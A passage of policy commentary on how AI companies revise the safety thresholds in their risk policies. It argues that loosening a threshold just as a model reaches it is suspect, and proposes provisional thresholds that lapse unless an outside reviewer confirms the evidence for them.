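Timing matters most when a revision loosens a rule. A company that tightens its policy after an accident has acted late, but nobody would want it to keep the old policy for the sake of consistency. Loosening a threshold just as a model reaches it is suspicious even when the argument for doing so is good, because the company would have had a motive to look for such an argument. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, a leading company will modify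 the threshold or find a way to ignore the event. He also expects companies to act on an obvious danger that falls just short of a threshold. He would prefer them to honour the threshold in both cases.

Under his rule, a badly worded threshold could stop a harmless model. That risk is worth accepting if the company can change the wording for the next model, because a short delay is easier to undo than a habit of moving thresholds when they start to matter.

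The companies do worst on independent review. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the company's policy, in consultation with a trust set up to hold the company to its mission. The trust can ask for an outside review of a risk report, but the policy does not require outsiders to examine a change to the thresholds before it takes effect. METR and GovAI can criticise a new threshold once the company is already using it.

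A company could make its revisions easier to judge by borrowing from Article 5.7. It could make any looser threshold provisional, name the evidence that would confirm or reverse it, and let it lapse after six months unless an outside reviewer agreed that the confirming evidence had been found. During that time it could report results against both the old and new thresholds. If Anthropic had continued to report whether its models could do an entry-level researcher's job, readers of its August risk report could have seen how much of the reassurance came from the new definition rather than from the models.
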